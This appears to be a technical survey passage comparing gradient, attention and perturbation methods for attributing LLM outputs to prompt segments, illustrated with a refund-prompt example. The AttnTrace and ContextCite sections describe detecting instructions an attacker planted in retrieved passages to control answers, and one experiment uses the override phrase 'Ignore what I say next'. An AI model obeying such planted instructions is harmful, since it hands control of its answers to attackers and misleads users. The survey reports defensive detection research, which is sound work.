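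Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP in 2024 on models that are now old. They replaced input tokens in order of their scores, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. For Llama 2 7B predicting the next word of Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93. The next-best method, which combines attention weights with gradients, scored 9.79. Integrated gradients scored 4.05, and gradient times input scored 0.18. AttnLRP also scored highest on film reviews, with 2.50 compared with 1.72 for an earlier version of LRP.

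Achtibat and colleagues also checked how often the top-scoring token lay inside the passage annotators marked as the answer to a question. For Mixtral 8x7B, the figure was 96% with AttnLRP and 56% with gradient times input. They present this as a test of plausibility, not faithfulness.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order in which software performs a calculation. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If the software multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule of equal halves gives the three inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The leave-one-out scores are all 24 in either case, because removing any input takes the product to zero.

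AttnLRP also gave different scores for two small attention networks that computed identical outputs but grouped their multiplications differently. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, because gradients depend only on the function a network computes.

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman et al., 2025) found that earlier LRP methods for transformers broke conservation because they assigned no relevance to positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order. This omission could matter when a rule has a different effect at the start of a prompt than at the end.

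### Newer one-pass methods

Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes, from January 2026, generalise the gradient norm. The model's final layer produces a vector, and each method measures how strongly a token can move that vector in a chosen direction. To explain one logit, the direction is the weights the model uses to compute that logit, which gives the ordinary gradient norm. The versions for the full distribution and for uncertainty use other directions. An engineer could use the weights for "Yes" minus the weights for "No", which would give the gradient norm for Δ. Any direction takes a single backward pass.

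The Scopes' advantage over older methods is statistically clear but often small. On one benchmark with Llama-3.2 1B, removing the top-scoring tokens lowered the log-probability measure by 1.32 with the two best Scopes and 1.28 with gradient times input. Removing random tokens lowered it by 0.26. Like any gradient norm, the Scopes have no sign. Liu and colleagues saw raised scores for early tokens in one example. They attribute these to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

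Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM, also from January 2026, combines gradients with attention. For each layer and token, it does the following:

1. Take the value vector, the information that the attention block reads from the token.
2. Multiply each entry by the slope of the target logit with respect to the matching entry of the attention block's output.
3. Add up the results and multiply the total by a weight based on how well the token matches what the current position is looking for.
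4. Replace a negative total with zero.

The method then adds the scores from several layers. It took 0.32 seconds per review, half as long as gradient times input. But step 4 hides evidence against the answer, as in CAGE.

Huang and Chan proposed Grad-ELLM along with two metrics for evaluating it. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both main models under the metric that measures how much the output changes when high-scoring words are removed. But on one of the models, the lead came entirely from one of the five datasets, and plain attention scores had a higher average without that dataset. Huang and Chan also used whichever number of layers did best for each dataset and model, which further weakens the result. No method clearly won under the other metric.

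Jantsch and colleagues' method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, has stronger results. It carries the weights that produce the target logit backward through a simplified, linear version of the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it had the best combined score on all three datasets. Its lead was largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. It scored 30.2 there, and the next best method scored 11.9. However, Jantsch and colleagues didn't include AttnLRP in the input-token comparison. They also note that explaining a single logit misses parts of the model that work by lowering the logits of rival tokens. A contrastive target should pick up these parts for the chosen rival.

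### Why a slope can mispredict a deletion

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in an embedding, but an engineer who deletes or rewrites a sentence makes a large change, and the gradient may be different by the end of it. Deletion also removes many tokens at once, shifts the positions of later ones and redistributes attention over the remaining text. Setting the sentence's embeddings to zero isn't equivalent to deleting it, because the zeroed tokens stay in place and can still receive attention.

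Integrated gradients accounts for a larger change in the input, but its scores can still misrepresent the effect of deleting part of it. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero. Along the path from the baseline to these values, x₁ is the smaller input, so it gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. But removing either input by setting it to the baseline would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, an instruction in a prompt could get a score of zero even though the answer depends on it.

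You and colleagues measured the mismatch on BERT, a small older model, which they trained to classify film reviews. They masked one token at a time and compared the change in the logit with each method's scores:

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, short reviews | Correlation with leave-one-out, long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

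CP-LRP is an earlier version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values. You et al. conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error. The rule is a linear approximation, so it can miss the large shift in attention when a token is removed.

Yet when many tokens were removed in order of their scores, AttnLRP beat the leave-one-out scores themselves, by 0.83 to 0.78 on short reviews and by 6.36 to 3.14 on long ones. One likely reason is that when two words carry the same evidence, removing either one has little effect, so leave-one-out ranks both too low. AttnLRP may therefore be better at finding a group of suspect lines than at predicting the effect of deleting one of them. BERT doesn't generate text, though, and the correlations could be different for a large language model.

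The effect of rewriting a sentence is harder to predict than the effect of deleting it. If the shop changes "Refunds end 30 days after purchase" to "Never grant a refund after day 30", the word "Never" has no score, because it wasn't in the prompt when the software computed the gradients. If the edit swaps only one token, the engineer can estimate its effect by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the new and old embeddings, but this again assumes that the gradient stays constant over a large change. Running the model on the edited prompt takes one forward pass and gives the actual value of Δ.

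## Scores from attention

A model produces attention weights every time it runs, so they don't require the backward pass that gradient scores need. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so they can be plotted directly as a heat map, but they are easy to misread.

### What an attention weight measures

Each attention block contains several heads, which do the same calculation with different learned numbers. A head gives every token a query, a key and a value, three lists of numbers that it computes from the token's current representation. To update a position, the head compares that position's query with the key of each token so far:

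score of token j = (query · key of j) / √(length of the key)

Softmax turns these scores into weights. The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a head at the position where the refund model is about to answer has only three tokens to attend to: the first token of the prompt, "30" from the rule and "45" from the worked example. The numbers are invented. For each token, the fourth column gives the change in Δ if the head passed on that token's value at full weight.

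| Token | Score | Weight | Effect of value on Δ | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1.79 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "30" | 0 | 0.1 | −9.0 | −0.90 |
| "45" | 1.10 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |

The attention weights rank "30" last, but it has the largest effect on the answer, and it pushes the model away from the error. The weights show neither the size nor the direction of this effect, because they leave out the value vectors and are never negative. They also can't explain why the model preferred "Yes" to "No". The model computes them before it picks a token, so they are the same for both answers.

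A real model has many such heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, which gives 1,024 weights for each pair of tokens. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini reads a football report and states the lengths of a kicker's field goals. One head in layer 19 attends to exactly those numbers in the report, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over heads therefore mixes useful weights with useless ones.

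Attention weights are also harder to interpret in later layers. After the first layer, a token's representation already contains information from earlier tokens, so a high weight on the full stop after the worked example may reflect the whole line. Residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, also carry information to later layers, and attention weights don't measure this.

### Attention sinks

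The largest attention weights often fall on a token that carries almost no information. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token in GPT-2 Medium receives 52% of all attention, and that Llama and DeepSeek models behave similarly. In the refund prompt, the role line would therefore rank highest on the heat map for almost any answer.

Whether a token becomes a sink depends more on its position than on its meaning. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces the effect to causal masking, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every later token can therefore attend to the first token, which receives no information from them. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes models trained with one fixed token at a chosen position. When that position was near the start of the text, the fixed token became the sink. When it was more than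 about 16 tokens in, the first token was the sink again.

A sink can receive a large attention weight but contribute little content. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. The model still depends on the sink. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), predictions get drastically worse when a memory-saving system discards the first few tokens, and keeping four of them prevents this.

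Researchers disagree about the sink's purpose. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head may put its attention on the sink when no token is relevant. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that the sink keeps the model from mixing too much information between tokens. Some newer designs add a gate that lets a head output nothing. This removes one reason for a sink, so the problem will vary between models.

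An engineer can drop the first token and rescale the rest. In the three-token example, this gives "30" a weight of 0.25 and "45" a weight of 0.75, which is still the wrong order.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to follow information through all the layers:

1. In each layer, average the weights over the heads. This gives a table W with one row for each receiving position.
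2. Account for the residual connection by computing A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the table in which every token keeps its own information.
3. Multiply the tables together, from the last layer down to the first.

The multiplication covers every path from an input token to the final position. As in CAGE, the weights along each path are multiplied, and the products for all the paths are added.

Attention rollout assumes that influence combines linearly, with each layer passing on information in proportion to its attention weights. It ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, and it fixes the residual connection's share at one half. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as an approximation of how attention spreads information, rather than a record of what happens to the model's internal representations.

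Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an unknown-word token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a film-review model, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

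Neither model used causal masking. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a model with masking, rollout would favour early tokens, and simple arithmetic shows how badly. Suppose that in every layer, "45" gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to itself, while the answer position gives 0.6 to the first token, 0.2 to "45" and 0.2 to itself. Rollout then divides the credit for the answer as follows:

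| Layers | First token | "45" | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.984 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 32 | over 0.999999 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |

In a causal language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. Abnar and Zuidema recommend adjusting the attention weights for the number of tokens each position can attend to before using rollout.

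Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, give three more reasons why rollout blurs. The influence of distant tokens shrinks through the layers of a deep model, token representations grow more alike from layer to layer, and softmax spreads attention more thinly as the text gets longer. For example, a token whose score is 3 higher than all the others gets a weight of 0.17 among 100 tokens but 0.002 among 10,000. Rollout then adds up many weak paths, which can hide the few strong ones.

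Lan and colleagues compared methods on 350 reading questions with Llama 3.1-8B. They measured how highly each method ranked the words of the correct answer in the text. Rollout scored 0.147, barely above the 0.113 for random scores, while AttnLRP scored 0.565. When they tested faithfulness by hiding tokens in order of their scores, rollout got 0.082 and AttnLRP got 0.323.

Their own method, MACS, also uses only attention weights. It takes the highest weight across heads in each layer, instead of the average, and multiplies these across layers, with a floor so that one low weight can't reduce a token's score to almost zero. MACS scored 0.601 and 0.315 on the same tests. The weights evidently contain useful information about the input that rollout loses.

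### The dispute of 2019

Researchers were already arguing about attention before rollout appeared. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied BiLSTMs, older networks that process text in both directions, with a single attention layer added to combine the words. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

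Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores was about 0.3. Attention agreed much more closely with gradients in a simpler network that doesn't mix neighbouring words before applying attention (0.65, compared with 0.37). This suggests that mixing contributes to the disagreement, and transformers mix words in every layer.

Jain and Wallace tested their other requirement by changing the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. In many cases, shuffling the weights barely changed the output. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights fell mainly on "waste" and the substitute weights on "was", but the prediction was the same.

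Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace picked new ones for each text separately, so no actual model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

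They first froze attention so that every word got equal weight. On one news dataset, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the network hardly needed attention there and the dataset couldn't settle the question. They then trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while using different attention. This worked, but the attention weights usually couldn't move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had.

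Finally, they gave the weights to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation. If the substitute weights were equally good explanations, they should have helped this model equally:

| Weights given to the simple model | F1, film reviews | F1, diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Substitute attention | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter. But on a third dataset, about anaemia, the substitute weights did as well as the originals.

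After this exchange, both sides agreed that a model can reach the same prediction with quite different attention, so an attention heat map is not the only possible explanation of an output. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention mainly as a plausible explanation and didn't show that it predicts the effect of deleting a word. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded from similar experiments that attention "noisily predicts" importance and that rankings based on gradients often do better.

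*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate was mostly about networks with one attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many. For language models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that averaged attention came close to ablation-based scores on some models and was very inaccurate on others. An engineer can't tell which kind of model they have without changing parts of the input and measuring the effects.

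### AtMan: suppressing attention to one token

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *AtMan*, measure effects by changing attention instead of reading it:

1. Run the model on the prompt with a chosen reply and record the loss, which rises as the reply becomes less likely.
2. Multiply every attention score for one token by 0.1, in all heads and layers, before softmax.
3. Run the model again. The rise in loss is the token's score.
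4. Repeat for every other token.

With the text "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target "fries", the highest score went to "burgers".

A token's score can be positive or negative, because suppressing the token can make the reply less or more likely. Each run also produces new logits, so an engineer could get a contrastive score by recording Δ instead of the loss. Suppressing a token is different from deleting it, because step 2, taken literally, doesn't change an attention score of zero, such as the one for "30" in the three-token example, and it strengthens attention where the attention score is negative.

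AtMan needs one forward pass for the original prompt and one more for each token. It uses almost no extra memory, while gradient methods can need about twice as much memory as a forward pass. Suppressing whole paragraphs instead of single tokens reduces the number of passes, to six for the refund prompt. AtMan can also suppress tokens with similar embeddings together, which could help when two worked examples contain the same mistake. Deiseroth and colleagues developed that option mainly for images.

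On a reading-comprehension dataset with the model GPT-J, AtMan found the labelled answer with an average precision of 73.7, compared with 72.7 for the best gradient-based method and 49.5 for integrated gradients. That test measures plausibility. In Lan and colleagues' faithfulness test on the newer Llama 3.1-8B, AtMan scored only 0.055, no better than rollout.

### AT2: learning which heads to use

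Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, uses ablation to find out which heads are informative:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's replies.
2. For each prompt, hide a random half or so of the tokens and record the probability of the reply. Do this 32 times.
3. Fit one coefficient per head, so that the weighted attention predicts the measured changes as well as possible.
4. For a new prompt, multiply each head's attention to a segment by that head's coefficient and add up the results.

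The training takes about 64,000 forward passes but is done only once per model. After that, scoring a reply takes less than half as long as a forward pass.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summarisation and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Its scores predicted the effect of ablations about as well as a method that runs many ablations on every new prompt, and better than averaged attention or gradients. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, so a team wouldn't need thousands of its own prompts.

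*Learning to Attribute with Attention* also used the scores to edit prompts. For questions that required two passages out of several, it kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and had the model answer again. The answers improved, and they improved more than when the passages were chosen using averaged attention or 32 ablations per prompt. This is direct evidence that the scores can guide a useful edit, though removing irrelevant passages is easier than finding a faulty instruction.

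AT2's formula limits its usefulness for debugging because its only inputs are attention weights, which for a one-word reply are the same whether the word is "Yes" or "No". A head that reliably attends to relevant text will attend to both the 30-day rule and the faulty example, and AT2 may then score both as supporting the wrong answer.

### AttnTrace: searching long prompts

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) looks for passages that an attacker has planted in a long prompt to control the answer. The paper reports two problems with averaging attention. Within a passage, attention gathers on a few tokens such as full stops, so averaging over all the tokens gives the passage a low score. And when several passages support the same answer, they share the attention, so each gets less. If the three-token example had another token with the same score as "45", the two would each have a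 weight of 0.23, instead of the 0.30 that "45" has now.

AttnTrace addresses both problems:

1. Divide the text into passages and draw a random 40% of them.
2. Run the model on this shorter prompt together with the original reply.
3. Score each passage by the average attention to its five most-attended tokens.
4. Repeat 30 times and average the scores.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used prompts with 50 retrieved passages, into which an attacker had introduced up to five false ones. Each method named five suspects:

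| Method | Share of suspects that were false passages | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| TracLLM, a search based on perturbation | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| Averaged attention | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.27 | 27.1 |

Leave-one-out did badly because the false passages were redundant. Plain attention did surprisingly well for less than a second of computing.

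Wang and colleagues also removed the five suspect passages and reran the model. In prompts averaging about 11,000 words, planted instructions controlled the answer 77% of the time before the removal and 1% afterwards. The drop confirms that the five passages included the cause, but removing them all at once doesn't show which of them mattered.

The method also worked on models whose weights are secret. When attention scores were computed on Llama-3.1-8B instead, removing the text they flagged cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. Using a substitute model may not work for every bug, because a planted command affects most models in the same way, but a conflict between a rule and a worked example may not.

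### When attention is worth using

Engineers can use raw attention to answer narrow questions about the model itself. Bau Lab recommends it for studying a single layer, for exploration and for simple checks, such as whether a model attends to padding. An engineer could check whether any head attends directly to the 30-day rule when the model answers. If none does, that is still weak evidence that the model ignored the rule, because the model may have used the rule's content indirectly, through later tokens.

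AtMan and AT2 connect attention to measured changes in the output, which makes their scores a better basis for editing a prompt. For the five-line refund prompt, they offer little over deleting each line in turn, and training AT2 takes as much computation as diagnosing 12,800 such failures that way. Attention scores are more useful when a prompt contains hundreds of passages or a shop has thousands of failures to sort. AttnTrace can then narrow the prompt to a few suspect passages, which the engineer can delete separately and together.

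## Scores from removing or changing parts of the prompt

Perturbation methods directly measure what a deletion does, whereas gradients and attention weights give only indirect evidence. However, perturbation methods require more runs of the model.

### Leave-one-out scores

The simplest perturbation score is the leave-one-out score from the earlier examples:

score of segment i = target for the full prompt − target for the prompt without i

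For the refund prompt, the target is again Δ, which is also the log-odds of "Yes". Here is a new set of invented probabilities, with scores calculated from unrounded log-odds:

| Prompt | P(Yes) | Log-odds | Score of the missing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.80 | 1.39 | – |
| Without the tone line | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| Without the rule | 0.90 | 2.20 | −0.81 |
| Without the worked example | 0.30 | −0.85 | 2.23 |

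The answer changes when a line's score exceeds the log-odds of the full prompt, 1.39. Only the worked example passes that mark.

Equal changes in probability can also have very different log-odds scores. Falls from 0.99 to 0.95 and from 0.52 to 0.48 are both 0.04 in probability, but their scores are 1.65 and 0.16. The line deleted in the first case has much more influence, although only the second deletion changes the answer.

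For the deletion it measures, a leave-one-out score is correct by definition. The risk is in reading it as a ranking of causes.

### The same fault in two places

Suppose another shop's prompt contains the wrong example twice, and P(Yes) is again 0.80. Removing either copy alone lowers it to 0.78, and removing both lowers it to 0.30. Each copy scores only 0.12, little more than the tone line, while the pair scores 2.23. An engineer who deletes only high-scoring lines would leave both copies in the prompt.

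The Shapley value, the quantity behind SHAP, deals with this by dividing credit among parts that work together. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it splits a payoff among players. The calculation adds the segments one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes on arrival:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of (target with i and the segments before it − target with only the segments before it)

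The arithmetic is shorter if the other lines stay in place and the two copies are the only players. Adding either copy first raises the log-odds from −0.85 to 1.27, a gain of 2.11 when calculated from unrounded values. Adding the second copy raises them by another 0.12. Each copy comes first in half the orders, so each gets a value of (2.11 + 0.12) / 2 = 1.12, and the two values add up to the pair's full effect.

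A score of 1.12 flags both copies as possible causes, but it greatly overstates the effect of deleting only one. As in the earlier SHAP example, the values would be the same if the model needed both copies to say "Yes". Leave-one-out scores would distinguish the two cases, because each copy would score 2.23 if both were needed, instead of 0.12. For a suspicious pair, the engineer learns most by deleting each copy alone and then both together.

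### Estimating scores from random deletions

A prompt with n segments has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so exact Shapley values soon become too expensive. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, estimate them from a sample:

1. Generate a reply to the full prompt.
2. Remove each token on its own and generate a reply each time.
3. Draw more combinations of tokens at random and generate replies to those.
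4. Measure how similar each reply is to the original.
5. Score each token by the average similarity when the prompt contains it minus the average when it doesn't.

Step 5 doesn't give exact Shapley values even with every combination included, because plain averages weight all combinations equally, while the Shapley value gives each size of combination the same total weight. If the software skips step 3, the tokens rank exactly as they would by leave-one-out on the same similarity measure, so duplicated segments again score too low. In Horovicz and Goldshmidt's test, random combinations improved on single removals only once the sample covered about 40% of all combinations. The necessary share may be smaller for longer prompts, but 40% of the combinations for 20 segments would require about 420,000 replies.

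TokenSHAP provides only thin evidence that its scores identify the words that matter. Its test compared the scores of real words in prompts with those of random words inserted among them. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so 0.017 suggests the test is noisy.

ContextCite, an earlier method from the group behind AT2, makes better use of random deletions. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, split the text supplied to the model into segments, usually sentences, and proceed as follows:

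1. Keep or drop each segment at random, with equal probability.
2. Run the model on what remains and record the probability of the original reply, using teacher forcing.
3. Repeat this 32 times or more, and convert the probabilities to log-odds.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the segments present.
5. Use the weights in the formula as attribution scores.

The formula is:

log-odds of the reply ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

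Here vᵢ is 1 if segment i is present and 0 if it is missing, and wᵢ is its score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large scores and sets many scores to exactly zero. This suits the problem because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of influential segments, but only with the logarithm of the total number of segments. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

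Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and question answering with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradient norms and text similarity. Its top-scoring sentences mattered more to the reply, and its scores better predicted the effect of random deletions. The random-deletion test somewhat favours ContextCite, because the method learns from the same kind of deletion. Scores for single words predicted the effect of deletions less well than scores for sentences, possibly because words depend more on each other.

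The method also found planted instructions, ranking them first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and in 85% to 90% of cases in two sets of about 20 prompts on Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also kept only the top-scoring sentences and had the model answer again, which improved its answers. They note that this helps when irrelevant text has distracted the model, but not when the model relied on the wrong source. In the refund prompt, this filtering would keep the wrong example.

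Repeated information is a weakness here too, because a linear formula assumes that each segment always has the same effect. The table shows the best linear fit for the prompt with two copies of the wrong example, ignoring LASSO's penalty:

| Copies present | Actual log-odds | Fitted log-odds | Actual P(Yes) | Fitted P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.85 | −0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| One | 1.27 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
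| Both | 1.39 | 1.88 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Each copy gets a weight of 1.12, the same as its Shapley value, so the engineer would notice both. But the formula predicts that deleting one copy lowers P(Yes) by 0.19, while the actual drop is 0.02. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest catching such errors by leaving a few random deletions out of the fit and checking the formula's predictions against them.

### Fitting a regression to every combination

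A formula can also include terms for pairs of segments. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner did this in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (March 2026) for one small task, completing "3+2=". The prompt could begin with one of seven instructions or none, followed by any subset of ten worked sums, five of them wrong. They ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts on Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The formula's target was the probability of "5" divided by its probability when the prompt contained only "3+2=".

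The regressions with one weight per component explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and 77% for GPT-OSS, and their weights correlated with Shapley values at 0.97 or higher. Adding combinations of up to four examples raised the explained variation to about 85% for Mistral but only about 80% for GPT-OSS. Most of the influence in this task was therefore additive, so a simple list of scores described it fairly well.

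Wrong examples hurt both models, but their effects often overlapped. Among the pairs of wrong examples that a selection procedure kept in the regression, the interaction term was positive for 11 of 14 pairs for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS, meaning that the two examples together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. This is a milder version of the duplicate problem in the refund prompt.

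The effects of the instructions were less predictable. "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered GPT-OSS's score by 3.06 on average, slightly more than "Ignore what I say next", which lowered it by 2.93. A person rereading the prompt would be unlikely to suspect the math expert instruction. But these results are for a single sum, and the same instruction could help with another task.

### Searching for a combination of tokens

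An engineer who suspects that several parts of a prompt work together can search for the combination directly. *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024; republished as *JoPA*, 2025) gives the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Deleting either "doctor" or "patient" changes little because the remaining word still suggests the deleted one. A method that removes one word at a time may therefore give the top score to "his".

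JoPA looks for the k tokens whose joint removal makes the original reply least likely:

1. Compute gradients once, and provisionally select the k tokens with the largest.
2. Swap one selected token for one outside the selection, choosing at random but favouring large gradients.
3. Keep the swap if it lowers the probability of the reply further.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

Chang and colleagues removed three tokens from each of about 110 prompts per dataset. On news prompts with Llama 2 7B, the original reply kept an average of 60% of its probability when the tokens were chosen by JoPA, 91% when they were chosen by a method that scores tokens one at a time, and 94% when they were chosen at random. With Vicuna 7B, the results for JoPA and one-at-a-time scoring were much closer, at 32% and 38%.

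JoPA has an advantage in this test because it searches for the same fall in probability that the test measures. But the model's newly generated replies also differed more from the originals, which gives JoPA some independent support.

JoPA outputs a set of tokens without individual scores. The set contains only text that supported the reply, so a rule that opposed the error won't appear. JoPA also needs gradients, so it doesn't work on a closed model. For a short prompt, the engineer can try every pair of segments, since six segments make only 15 pairs. A guided search becomes worthwhile for a longer prompt, such as one with 100 segments, which make 4,950 pairs.

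### Deletion, masking and replacement

"Removing" a segment can mean several things, and each answers a different question about the prompt. The invented results below are for the wrong example in the original refund prompt, where P(Yes) starts at 0.80:

| Change to the worked example | P(Yes) | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0.30 | 2.23 | The effect of having the example at all |
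| Mask it, keeping its place | 0.35 | 2.01 | The effect of its content |
| Replace it with a correct refund on day 20 | 0.45 | 1.59 | The effect of this example compared with a valid "Yes" |
| Change its answer to "No" | 0.10 | 3.58 | The effect of the wrong answer compared with the right one |

Deletion matches an edit the shop could make, but it can change the meaning of the surrounding text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. Similarly, if a prompt later mentions "the limit above", deleting the rule would break that reference, and part of the rule's score would come from the broken reference.

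Masking keeps the prompt's layout, either by putting a placeholder where the text was or by leaving the tokens in position and stopping the model from attending to them. This separates the effect of a segment's content from the effects of its length and position, but no written prompt can reproduce blocked attention. Both deletion and masking can also produce inputs unlike the model's training data.

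Replacing part of a prompt usually leaves more natural text than removing it, and makes the comparison explicit. If the shop wants to keep a worked example for its format, the last two rows of the table are more useful than the first. Lauziere and colleagues' design includes such comparisons because it puts different instructions in the same slot. But a replacement has its own effects, so a score of 3.58 combines the harm of the old answer with the help of the new one.

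*Noiser* adds random noise to the token embeddings, which avoids leaving gaps or introducing new words. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's predicted token unchanged. It then takes the smallest of these limits, adds that much noise to each token in turn and records how far the probability of the prediction falls. Using so little noise is meant to keep the input close to the kind the model was trained on.

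Across three tasks and six models, Noiser had the highest faithfulness score in every comparison with nine other methods. On biographies, it averaged 5.58, while the runner-up, which removes tokens in turn, averaged 3.67, where zero means no better than random. But the test blanks out parts of the embeddings, which probably favours Noiser because it also disturbs embeddings. On the two tasks with a single correct answer, the researchers kept only prompts that the model got right, so those results don't cover wrong answers.

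It is also hard to choose an edit based on a token's sensitivity to noise. A token may be sensitive because its exact value matters, as with "30" in the rule, but the engineer still wouldn't know whether to delete, move or reword the rule.

### When the model returns only text

With a commercial model that returns only text, the engineer can still change the prompt. But two replies to the same prompt often differ by chance, so a single "No" after a deletion might not be due to the deletion.

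Repeated sampling turns replies into an estimate of P(Yes). If m replies contain a share p of "Yes" answers, the standard error, which measures the typical error in that share, is the square root of p(1 − p)/m. A common rough test is whether two shares differ by more than twice the standard error of their difference. Using the probabilities from the leave-one-out table, this is how many replies each version of the prompt would need:

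| Deleted line | P(Yes), before and after | Replies needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.80, 0.30 | about 6 |
| Rule | 0.80, 0.90 | about 100 |
| Tone line | 0.80, 0.79 | about 13,000 |

The approximation is poor for samples as small as six, so 20 would be safer. Finding a line with a large effect still takes only a small sample. Proving that a line has almost no effect takes a very large one, but debugging rarely requires that.

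Counting works when the engineer can sort replies into right and wrong. Lauziere and colleagues suggest using such results from several random seeds in their regression, though they haven't demonstrated it. For open-ended replies, most methods measure similarity to the original reply. TokenSHAP uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to unusual ones. By this measure, "Yes, you can have a refund" is close to "No, you can't have a refund", while a polite rewording of the same decision can look very different. The line of the prompt that sets the tone may then get the highest scores.

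Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare meanings and allow for random variation. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), has four steps:

1. Sample several replies to the original prompt.
2. Replace one token with a close neighbour, a token with a similar embedding, and sample several more replies.
3. Convert every reply into an embedding that represents its meaning, and measure the distances between them.
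4. Compare the distances between the two groups with the distances inside each group.

Replies to the original prompt already differ from each other, and those differences show how much variation to expect from chance. The score, called the energy distance, subtracts this variation:

score = 2 × average distance between groups − average distance within group 1 − average distance within group 2

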